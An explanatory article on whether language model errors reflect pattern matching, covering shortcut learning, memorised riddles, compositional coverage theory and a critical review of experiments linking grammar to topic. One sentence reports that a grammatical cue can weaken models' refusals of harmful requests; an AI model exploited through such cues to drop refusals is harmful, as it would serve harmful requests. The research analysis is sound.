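# Pattern matching as an explanation of language model failures

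## What does it mean to call a language model a pattern matcher?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, pattern matching means answering a question based on its resemblance to examples seen in training. Critics often use the phrase to explain the odd mistakes of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a model answered "France". The question is nonsense, but it has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", with an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb.

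The example comes from *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, in which Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argued that models can associate a sentence's grammar with a subject area and answer from the grammar alone. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, described the fault as repeating learned patterns instead of reasoning. A reader could easily conclude more broadly that language models are pattern-matching machines and that irrelevant context can cause them to make mistakes.

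The Paris question is an extreme case. Shaib and colleagues trained one model in three sizes on sentences in which grammar and topic always went together, and even these models gave the trained answer to only 13 to 24 percent of such nonsense prompts. The broader conclusion also combines several claims about how models work that predict different mistakes.

### How a language model produces an answer

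A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers train it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Training usually has at least two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's settings so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of general text (about three trillion tokens for OLMo-2, the model that Shaib and colleagues used). Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Both stages reward the model for reproducing regularities in the examples, without marking which features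 of a question make its answer right.

In 2022 researchers found that models solve more simple logic and maths problems if the prompt includes worked examples or asks the model to think step by step. The intermediate text the model writes in response is called its chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the first was OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A chain of thought lets a model use the result of one step in the next, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. Some well-known failures come from models that had to answer without a chain of thought, so it matters which kind of model a test used.

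### Where the idea comes from

Researchers suspected that neural networks succeed for the wrong reasons before there were chatbots. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of these networks' failures share one cause, a reliance on shortcuts. A network that seems to recognise cows may be relying on the grass behind them, so it fails when the cow is on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

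Their simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. During training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures laid out the same way but dropped to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to determine which one the researchers intended. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a test can distinguish the intended rule from an unintended one only if it differs systematically from the training data.

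The best-known version of the charge that language models are pattern matchers is the phrase "stochastic parrot", from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. It argues that language pairs form with meaning but the training data contain only form, so a model trained on them has no access to meaning, and readers supply the sense they find in its output. In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), the linguist Emily Bender said that the technology is at base "about pattern recognition" and that the training data supply the patterns.

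Calling a language model a pattern matcher is mainly a claim about whether it understands, and does little to predict which questions it will get wrong. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model understood anything. Claims about how a model produces its answers are easier to test.

### Four claims under one name

People usually contrast pattern matching with applying a general procedure. Long multiplication, for example, gives the right product for any two numbers, including numbers nobody has multiplied before, however the question is phrased. People who call a model a pattern matcher are denying that it works like this, but they have at least four different ideas of what it does instead.

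The simplest meaning is that the model recalls stored answers. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 such riddles so that they no longer needed a trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 percent on the originals and 50.7 percent on the altered versions. To measure memorisation, the team also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models did better on the originals they had memorised more firmly and worse on the altered versions of those riddles, as one would expect if they were reproducing stored solutions. The models answered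 with extended reasoning switched off, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled most of the altered riddles sensibly.

A model that relies on a shortcut need not have stored the answer. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and an answer that holds in the training data but not in general. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the feature that determines the right answer. Shortcuts could explain some of the riddle errors, since a model may give a trick answer to anything that looks like a riddle, whether or not it has seen that riddle before. The Paris example seems to mix shortcut and memory. The grammar may signal that the answer should be a country, but the link from Paris to France has to come from somewhere else.

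A more generous account is that models recombine fragments that behaved alike in the training data. Suppose the training text shows "Shakespeare" and "the author of Hamlet" leading to the same answers in several questions, such as those about birthplace or century. A learner could then swap one for the other and answer a question about where the author of Hamlet died, even if the training text only asked where Shakespeare died. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) defines pattern matching in this way, and calls all the inputs that a learner can reach from its training examples by such swaps its coverage. Recombination can produce correct answers to many questions that appear nowhere in the training data. Unlike a general procedure, it gives the learner no basis for answering questions outside its coverage.

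The last claim comes from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who proposed in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM that language models perform "approximate retrieval". *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) contrasts this with a database, which looks up a record and returns it exactly. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many places, so it can't guarantee that its recall is exact or its conclusions are sound. By 2026 he placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though nearer to pattern matching, as he told Quanta Magazine. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. On his account, the extra words make a useful continuation more likely, and their meaning may not matter much.

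Approximate retrieval is the loosest of these ideas because "approximate" does not specify how far an answer may be from anything in the training text. If any distance is allowed, no result could count against the claim. However, Kambhampati did tie it to a test, in which renaming the objects and actions in a planning problem should lower the performance of a system that retrieves but not of a genuine planner.

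### What each claim predicts

Four changes to a question help distinguish these accounts: rewording it, adding irrelevant text, enlarging it (with more digits or steps, for example), and replacing it with one unlike anything in the training data. In the entries below, the renaming test is Kambhampati's own prediction, and the coverage limit is Chang and colleagues' own. Most of the other entries follow from the definitions.

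| Account | Reworded | Padded with irrelevant text | Enlarged | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Right while the wording still triggers the stored answer | Little change while the question stays recognisable | Wrong, perhaps with the answer to a familiar smaller version | Wrong, perhaps with the answer to a similar known question |
| Shortcuts | Right if the cue survives | Wrong if the padding adds a misleading cue or removes a useful one | Right only if the cue still goes with the right answer | Right on questions that resemble the training data, wrong where the correlation breaks |
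| Recombination | Right if training showed the new wording behaving like the old | Right only if training showed that such padding changes nothing | Right if the larger question lies within coverage | Right for new combinations within coverage, guesswork beyond it |
| Approximate retrieval | Worse as the wording moves away from familiar text | Worse as the padding makes other continuations likelier | Worse as similar examples become rare | Plausible, with no guarantee |
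| General procedure | Unchanged | Unchanged | Right, apart from slips that add up over many steps | Right wherever the procedure applies |

To ignore a new sentence that is useless, a learner needs something like a rule that sentences of this kind never affect the answer. Such a rule goes beyond the observed cases, and Chang and colleagues class this as a separate mechanism, outside pattern matching as they define it. This explains the padding entry for recombination, which may look odd because ignoring a useless sentence seems easy.

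Rewording a problem can fail to expose a stored answer, because several phrasings may trigger it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combined rewording with a second change, editing the numbers in a maths problem so that the old answer became wrong. When the models did not write out new reasoning, they still gave the old answer in roughly 30 percent of cases, which is a clear sign of memory. When they could reason afresh, the figure fell, to below 20 percent in most languages for the largest model. On more than 70 percent of paraphrased problems, the models usually got at least one of ten attempts right, and the paper treats this as evidence against surface pattern matching. It is evidence against dependence on exact wording, but the edited numbers are a better check for stored answers.

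Results from longer versions of a question also need careful interpretation, because a system can follow the right procedure and still make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a hundred-step problem without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. One would therefore expect accuracy to fall on longer problems for an imperfect calculator as well as for a pattern matcher.

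Success on longer problems is ambiguous too. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, studied tasks in which each next token depends only on a short stretch of recent text. They proved that in such tasks short training examples can contain every step that much longer solutions need. In their experiments on artificial data, networks trained on as little as one in a hundred billion of the possible solution paths could reproduce more than 95 percent of them. One could call this recombination, since every step was familiar, or the beginnings of a general procedure, since the complete solutions were new. Only problems that need a step missing from the training data can distinguish the two accounts.

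### How a model computes and how easily it is misled

The claim that irrelevant context leads models to wrong answers *because* they match patterns combines the question of how a model arrives at its answers with the question of how much a small or irrelevant change to the prompt affects them. These questions are better kept separate. A system could calculate correctly but use the wrong number, taken from a sentence unrelated to the question. Another could recall a stored answer and give it however much irrelevant text was added to the prompt.

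People are also easy to mislead. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. Both groups did well when soup was on a stove and someone turned the stove on, which warmed the soup. Both did much worse when the soup was on a table, where it would cool even with the stove on. People averaged 71 percent over the whole test, compared with 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87 percent for GPT-5.2.

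Studdiford and Lupyan think that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching, but they accept that inconsistent answers alone cannot establish this, because a system may understand a problem abstractly and not always use that understanding. They therefore looked in the models for neurons that responded to a scenario's specific content and neurons that responded to its structure, and disturbed each kind. The models contained both, and the content-sensitive neurons did more to make their answers resemble human ones. It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest systems, because the model that best matched people's answers, gemma-4-12b, was right only 61 percent of the time, and the more accurate frontier models resembled people less.

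Working step by step can even make a model easier to disturb. Nadgir and colleagues trained versions of a small model to solve equations. One version restated the current equation after every operation, and another only listed its operations. The version that restated the equation was more accurate, and when its answer was correct, its written steps were more often correct too. The researchers then randomly replaced some of the planned operations with others, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but a step-by-step solver has to undo it. When each operation had a 20 percent chance of being replaced, the version that restated the equation got 333 answers right, and the version that didn't got 473. A mistake in a restated equation tended to carry through every later step.

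## Can pattern matching be defined well enough to test?

Researchers have defined one sense of pattern matching, the recombination of familiar fragments, more exactly than any other. With this definition, they can work out before a test which questions a pure pattern matcher could answer.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made an earlier, looser attempt at a definition. It represented problems such as long multiplication as graphs of intermediate results, and proposed that models solve them by "linearized subgraph matching", which means reproducing stretches of working that resemble ones in the training data. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. The partial computations behind its correct answers had also appeared more often in the training data than those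 behind its wrong answers. This is what one would expect of a pattern matcher, but it is only a correlation. The paper also gave no rule for how much overlap with the training data was enough, so matching could explain a result only after the fact.

### Fragments that behave alike

Chang and colleagues supply such a rule. Their simplest case is a two-hop question, which has three parts and an answer t that takes two steps to reach:

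t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The first step, f₁, turns x₁ and x₂ into an intermediate value b. The second step, f₂, combines b with x₃. The learner's training data contains questions and answers but never b.

Suppose that x₁ is a person, x₂ a relation and x₃ something one might ask about. Ann's mother, Bob's aunt and Dan's boss are all the same woman, Carol, but the training data never mention her name. They contain four examples:

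| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | mother | birthplace | Leeds |
| Bob | aunt | birthplace | Leeds |
| Ann | mother | job | nurse |
| Dan | boss | hobby | chess |

The data does not include the job of Bob's aunt. However, "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" have the same answer in the only context they share, which is birthplace. A learner that treats the two phrases as interchangeable can therefore answer "nurse", the job of Ann's mother.

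The job of Dan's boss is not in the data either. The right answer is again "nurse", and the four examples contain both steps needed to reach it. But "Dan's boss" shares no context with the other two fragments, so there is no evidence that it behaves like them, and a learner that relies only on swaps has to guess.

To state this formally, let D be the set of training inputs and f the function that gives their answers. The fragments (x₁, x₂) and (x₁′, x₂′) are *functionally k-equivalent* in D if they meet two conditions:

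- D contains both (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₁′, x₂′, x₃) for at least k different values of x₃.
- f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₁′, x₂′, x₃) for every such x₃.

The full definition allows fragments at any positions in an input of fixed length. The *substitution graph* has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The *k-coverage* of D, or Coverₖ(D), is the set of inputs connected to a member of D by a path in this graph. Pattern matching in this sense can't generalize beyond k-coverage, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular network is limited in this way.

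In the example, the job of Bob's aunt lies inside 1-coverage and the job of Dan's boss lies outside it. The number k sets how much evidence a swap requires. With k = 2, the question about Bob's aunt would also fall outside, because the two fragments share only one context. Requiring more evidence can prevent errors, since two different women could both come from Leeds, and a learner using k = 1 would then give one of them the other's job. More data can also bring a question inside coverage. If the data gave Leeds as the birthplace of Dan's boss, her job would lie within 1-coverage too.

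Earlier researchers, including Dziri and colleagues, usually counted a question as familiar if each of its steps had appeared in training. By that standard, the question about Dan's boss is familiar, so a wrong answer to it would seem puzzling.

### What small networks did

Chang and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on artificial two-hop tasks. The main experiment used 50 tokens, and the researchers filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, so neither arithmetic nor general knowledge could help. They kept 30 percent of the entries in each table out of the training data. They separately tested the network on new combinations of entries it had seen and on questions that needed at least one entry it had not seen.

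When a question needed a missing entry, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance, however long the training lasted. Any learner would have had to guess, because nobody can infer an entry in a random table from the other entries. The result confirms that the task left no other way to find the answer, but it isn't evidence that these networks can only pattern match.

The new combinations are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, all of them were already within 1-coverage, so a learner that needed only one shared context could have answered every one. GPT-2 needed more evidence. In a run with 10,000 examples, it was more accurate on questions supported by more shared contexts, and its accuracy on the least supported questions still lagged after 50,000 passes through the data.

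The researchers also found that the network's internal activity was similar for pairs (x₁, x₂) with the same intermediate value, and more similar where the training data offered more evidence that they were equivalent. When the researchers replaced this activity with that of a pair with a different intermediate value, the network's answer tended to change to match. The network therefore seems to have used the equivalences, as the theory assumes.

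### How much data it takes

The theory also predicts how many training examples a learner needs to answer every new combination of familiar steps. In a rough version of the argument, n is the number of tokens and N is the number of training examples, drawn at random from the n³ possible inputs. Each input then appears in training with a probability p of about N/n³. The n² pairs (x₁, x₂) map to about n intermediate values, so roughly n pairs share each value.

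Two such pairs have about np² contexts in common on average. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ. For swaps to connect all n pairs, each pair needs a link to about one other, so this chance has to be about 1/n. Solving for N gives:

N ≈ nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

This omits some slowly growing factors. The exponent c is 2 when k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k increases. Chang and colleagues proved that this much data is enough and that, when k is 2 or more, some two-hop tasks require nearly this much. They measured an exponent of 2.26 for GPT-2, so it needed almost five times as many examples when the number of tokens doubled.

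The same was true of larger networks. The two-hop exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. On a three-hop task, it stayed between 2.50 and 2.61. On a task in which two separate pairs feed into the last step, it fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the networks grew, so size may help with some kinds of problem. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the data needed to answer without writing out intermediate steps grew exponentially with the number of steps.

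### When one part of a question matters twice

Swapping becomes harder when part of a question affects the answer by two routes. Suppose the question is what Ann calls her mother. Ann says "Mum", while Bob calls the same woman "Auntie". The relation x₂ helps to identify Carol and then also affects the answer directly:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

"Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" are no longer interchangeable, even though both refer to Carol. A learner can safely swap only fragments that also have the same x₂, which leaves far fewer shared contexts to learn from.

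On a task of this kind, GPT-2 fell short of full accuracy under its usual training even when the 50,000 training examples included most of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. The network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96 percent accuracy, but its internal activity still contained a separate version of each intermediate value for each x₂, so it answered most of the questions without forming a single representation of "Carol".

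Chang and colleagues then trained networks to write the intermediate value before the answer, a very short chain of thought. In the example, the network would write "Carol" and then "nurse". This greatly reduced the data needed. The exponent for three-hop tasks dropped from 2.58 to 1.76, and two-, three- and five-hop tasks needed similar amounts of data, because writing each step turns a long problem into a series of short ones. It also helped with the two-route task, but the network still fell short of full accuracy with the same training that was enough for ordinary two-hop questions.

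Chang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models have struggled with complex planning even when they write out their steps. The evidence for this is indirect, because their networks learned from correct intermediate values, each one token long, whereas a reasoning model writes its own long text and can go back over its work.

### What would count as more than pattern matching

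Chang and colleagues describe two ways in which a learner could answer questions outside its coverage. One, *property-based generalisation*, uses a fact that is true of an operation for all inputs. For example, a learner that knows that order doesn't matter in addition can work out a sum from its reversed version, even if it has never seen those two numbers swapped.

*Shared-operator generalisation* uses the same computation in different places. If Carol is Dan's boss, a person who knows that Carol is a nurse can use that fact to say what Carol does, and also as the second step in working out what Dan's boss does. The main experiments ruled this out by giving f₁ and f₂ different random tables. Facts about the world can be reused this way, and other researchers have tested whether networks do so.

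Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained networks on 40,000 single facts and kept 5 percent of them out of all two-hop training questions, which require combining two facts. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned the held-out facts but could not combine them. It passes text once through a stack of layers, each with its own settings, so a fact stored only in the early layers is unavailable for the second step. A network that ran the same layers repeatedly did learn to combine the held-out facts, but only long after it had memorised its training examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that an ordinary transformer could handle questions whose first fact it had never seen in a combination, but failed when this was true of the second fact.

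Coverage applies only to inputs of one fixed length, so it doesn't strictly apply to these studies, which mixed single facts with two-hop questions. Still, the successes are hard to explain by swaps, since no training question showed the held-out facts in combination. It seems much more likely that the models used the same computation twice.

Repeating the layers does not reliably solve the problem, however. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped network remained far from perfect on unfamiliar combinations, and the one Zhang and Chen tested in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) answered almost none of them. One likely reason is that Kohli and colleagues gave their networks about seven two-hop examples for each individual fact, while Zhang and Chen gave theirs two.

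Zhang and Chen then redesigned the looped network, and their best versions answered nearly all the unfamiliar questions, but only when training scored just the final answer, as many controlled studies do. When the networks instead learned to predict every token, as language models do, the most successful version peaked at 78 percent on average and then got worse. A limit or ability found in one of these small studies may therefore not carry over to a language model, even apart from the difference in size.

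### How far this reaches

With 50 tokens and three positions there are 125,000 possible inputs, and a computer can check which of them lie inside coverage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts 1,000 tokens long, there are about 10 to the power of 5,000, which is too many to check. Companies also seldom disclose their training data, and many real questions have more than one good answer, which the definition doesn't allow for. So nobody can determine whether a particular question lies inside a deployed model's coverage. If the model answers an unusual question correctly, its training data may have contained enough similar fragments, and if it fails, the cause may have nothing to do with coverage.

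The more general prediction can still be tested. A model should combine facts more reliably if it has seen them in varied combinations, and knowing each fact should not be enough. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people written in ordinary English. Their networks correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts, such as a person's date of birth, but only about 1 percent of two-hop questions, which combine two facts, such as the birth date of someone's closest friend. The team then added combined facts about some of the people to the training data, in nine formats. With the best format, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people reached 76 percent. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every format.

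Some evidence also comes from larger models and real computer code. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) looked at whole procedures, so their notion of equivalence differs from Chang's. They trained small networks to carry out sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Networks that gave only the final result did well on a new sequence only if training had included another sequence with the same overall effect. Otherwise, they scored near zero. A test can therefore appear to contain new problems when it is repeating familiar ones in a different form.

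The team saw a similar pattern when they trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict what short programs would output. Its accuracy rose substantially on programs that did the same job as others it had practised on, but barely rose on programs that did a new job. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence was the only cause. The team's small networks did much better when they learned to write out the result of every operation. They were then almost perfect on new sequences of the length they had practised, including those with a new overall effect, but their accuracy dropped when an operation appeared in a position it had rarely or never occupied during training.

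## Do models take sentence structure for meaning?

A language model can answer a question wrongly because of gaps in coverage, or because it relies on a shortcut even when it has learned the answer. Shaib and colleagues presented one such shortcut, a link between grammar and topic, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. Earlier researchers had found that models sometimes use particular words or crude features of grammar to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

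The study describes grammar in terms of syntactic templates, recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share the template determiner, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun. Such templates are common in training data, and models often reproduce them.

A template is only a rough description of a sentence's structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), the source of the traveler and fox examples, also compares "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot". These have the same template but different structures, because "with a spoon" describes the eating while "in the plot" describes the twist. Whether two sentences share a template also depends on how finely words are categorized. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly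 sit Paris clouded?" match if all adverbs count as the same, but the tags Shaib and colleagues used put "where" in a separate class of question adverbs.

### Training data in which grammar gives away the topic

Shaib and colleagues built training data in which they controlled the link between grammar and topic. They took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from T-REx, a large collection of facts. The domain was the relation between the two names, such as country, occupation, composer or headquarters location. Each relation had only one template, so the grammar of a sentence revealed its relation in all 21,606 training examples. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2 on these sentences.

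One of the sentences for the country relation was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". In the test, the model had to supply the last word. The researchers used five types of prompt:

| Prompt type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with ... |
| Synonym | The words, but not the template or the meaning | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to ... |
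| Antonym | The words, some of which become their opposites | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with ... |
| Disfluent | The words, which become nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under ... |
| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and ... |

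In-domain prompts used the pair's training template or a reworded version of it, while cross-domain prompts used the template of another relation. The correct answer stayed the same, so the model should still answer "France" when given "Paris" in a sentence that had been used only for occupations in training. A large drop in accuracy from in-domain to cross-domain prompts would mean the model's answer depended on the sentence around the name.

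The drop was large. The instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 completed 92 to 94 percent of the exact prompts correctly in-domain, and only 40 to 51 percent cross-domain. The researchers repeated the experiment with the base versions, which had gone through pretraining but not instruction tuning, and got similar results. These are the percentages of correct answers for the base versions:

| Model | Test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
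|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | In-domain | 91 | 92 | 91 | 14 | 47 |
| 1B | Cross-domain | 35 | 35 | 38 | 18 | 42 |
| 7B | In-domain | 92 | 92 | 91 | 28 | 60 |
| 7B | Cross-domain | 47 | 44 | 45 | 28 | 55 |
| 13B | In-domain | 94 | 92 | 92 | 7 | 81 |
| 13B | Cross-domain | 37 | 42 | 43 | 9 | 55 |

Replacing the words with synonyms or antonyms made almost no difference. Paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, lowered accuracy much more. The 1B model answered 92 percent of the in-domain synonym prompts correctly but only 47 percent of the paraphrases. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the models relied on grammar. The effect was smaller in the 13B model, which still got 81 percent of the paraphrases right.

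The disfluent prompts have the same template as the training sentences, so a model that relied on the template alone should have done well on them, but the instruction-tuned models got only 13 to 24 percent right. The base models did no better on nonsense in the right template than on nonsense in the wrong one, so the template alone didn't help them. The models usually answered complete nonsense incorrectly in this experiment, although Zewe wrote that they often still gave the correct answer.

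### What else the models may have relied on

The models may have needed some familiar words as well as the template. In the country sentence, the synonym and antonym versions both keep small words such as "is" and "a", while the disfluent version replaces them with "operates" and "every". The small words could account for some of the apparent effect of grammar. A test that kept them and replaced only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with nonsense would help separate their effect from that of grammar.

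The antonym prompts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Changing "have" to "lack" reverses the meaning of the country sentence, but changing "association" to "detachment" reverses it again. If Paris lacks a detachment from France, the two are connected, and "France" is a reasonable way to end the sentence. In another antonym prompt, the idea that two things rarely connect comes from "common ignorance", which also implies that they do connect. High scores on prompts like these don't show that the models ignored the meaning.

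A more basic problem is what the models could learn from the training data. This is an inference from the study's design that Shaib and colleagues did not test. They kept the wording of the sentences neutral, presumably so that it would not reveal the relation. As a result, the words "a fundamental association" could refer to a country, a capital, a language or a founder. The form of a sentence is then the main sign of which relation it is about, and a model that learns to use this sign has learned a pattern that is in the data. In ordinary questions, such as "Which country is Paris in?", the words identify the relation, so relying on grammar would be a mistake.

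Some of the reported errors fit this explanation. One model had learned to connect the United Kingdom with London. When the United Kingdom appeared in the sentence for the country relation, the model answered "England", which the test counted as wrong. The model had also learned to connect Catalonia with Spain. When Catalonia appeared in a sentence for the relation "instance of", which concerns what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province". Both answers roughly match the relation that the new sentence had expressed in training. Other errors were incoherent. Given a nonsense sentence about Langarud County in Iran, the model continued with "a white light".

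It is also unclear how an ideal model would have answered. To score well cross-domain, it would have to give the partner it had learned for each name, regardless of the rest of the sentence. That is close to memorising pairs of names, which Shaib and colleagues count as a separate fault. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can create a strong link between a sentence's form and a topic, and that this link survives a change of vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence that models follow the grammar instead of the words when the words make the question clear.

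### Telling grammar, words and memory apart

A wrong answer rarely reveals its cause, so Shaib and colleagues worked out what pattern of scores each kind of behaviour should produce across the five types of prompt. Apart from a model that has not learned the task at all, they distinguish five cases:

| Behaviour | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
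| Memorised pairs | High on everything | High on everything |
| Memorised prompts | High on exact only | Not needed to identify this case |
| Reliance on words | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low on everything |
| Reliance on syntax | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Much lower |

Low scores on antonym and disfluent prompts are a good sign, because an answer counts as "correct" if it matches the answer to the original question. A model that still gives this answer after the question has become its opposite, or nonsense, can't be relying much on what the question means.

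As with the pictures of stars and moons, a single accuracy figure on familiar-looking questions can't distinguish these cases. A test has to change the grammar and the meaning separately.

The fine-tuned OLMo-2 models fit none of these profiles exactly. They score high on antonyms, which suggests that they rely on syntax, but low on nonsense, which suggests that they rely on words. They probably recognise a kind of sentence by its grammar and vocabulary together.

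### Testing models that are already trained

Outside researchers can't control how GPT-4o learned its grammar, so Shaib and colleagues needed another way to test finished models. They used FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning examples that puts many tasks into fixed templates. One task, Sentiment140, is to decide whether a social media post is positive, negative or neutral. Another, E-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

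The test has three steps:

1. Give the model each item in several of the original templates, and record which answers are right.
2. For each item, call the templates that led to a right answer in-domain and those that led to a wrong answer cross-domain. Leave out items that the model got right in every template, since they have no cross-domain templates.
3. Rewrite the templates with synonyms, antonyms, nonsense or a new structure, and compare the scores for the two groups.

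These are some of the results, as percentages correct in-domain and then cross-domain:

| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 61 → 46 | 33 → 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 53 → 22 | 63 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 44 → 21 | 89 → 74 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 84 → 81 | 60 → 56 |

In most cases, a prompt that used synonyms did much worse if the model had failed with the original template. Scores dropped similarly on two other tasks. GPT-4o fell from 81 to 38 percent with synonyms on Newsroom, a news summarisation task, and from 80 to 64 percent on a commonsense task. But GPT-4o-mini's score on the antonym prompts for Newsroom rose from 47 to 70 percent.

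Individual answers also show models overlooking a change in meaning. One post in Sentiment140 described plans to make art and then play The Sims. Asked what the attitude of the post was *not*, GPT-4o-mini answered that it was positive. A model that recognised a familiar kind of question and overlooked the "not" would give this answer, but models might also miss a "not" for reasons unrelated to templates.

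Shaib and colleagues also found that the same grammatical cue can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

They interpret the results for Llama-4-Maverick differently. Its E-SNLI scores barely changed between in-domain and cross-domain prompts, which they take as a sign that it had memorised the items. But it did better with synonyms and paraphrases (72 to 84 percent) than with antonyms and nonsense (53 to 60 percent). A model that had memorised everything should do well on all of them, so these scores look at least partly like correct behaviour. On Sentiment140, its score dropped by 45 points with antonyms but did not drop with synonyms.

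OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models known to have trained on these two datasets, doesn't clearly support the grammar explanation either. In-domain, it scored 85 percent on Sentiment140 with synonyms, but only about 46 percent with antonyms and 15 percent with nonsense. By the study's profiles, this is closer to reliance on words than on syntax. GPT-4o-mini's results on E-SNLI are a better match for reliance on syntax, and they are the example the researchers use.

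None of the profiles easily explains GPT-4o's results on E-SNLI. It scored 44 percent in-domain when the instruction contained synonyms and 89 percent when the instruction was nonsense. Perhaps the rest of the prompt was enough to show the task, and a meaningful but oddly worded instruction only interfered. If so, a high score on nonsense need not mean that the instruction's grammar triggered the answer.

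### Objections to the test

The main weakness is that the model's own answers determine what counts as in-domain. If a template asks about sentiment in a confusing way, the model will often fail with it, so the template will count as cross-domain. A version with synonyms will probably be confusing too, and the model will fail again. This lowers the cross-domain score even if the model associates no grammar with any topic. Leaving out the items that the model got right in every template also removes the cases in which it was least sensitive to wording.

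The test therefore gives good evidence that some phrasings reliably work better than others for a given model. It cannot show on its own that a link between grammar and topic in the training data causes the difference. To show that, researchers would need to know which templates were in the model's training data and how often each appeared with each topic. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm whether those models were trained on FlanV2.

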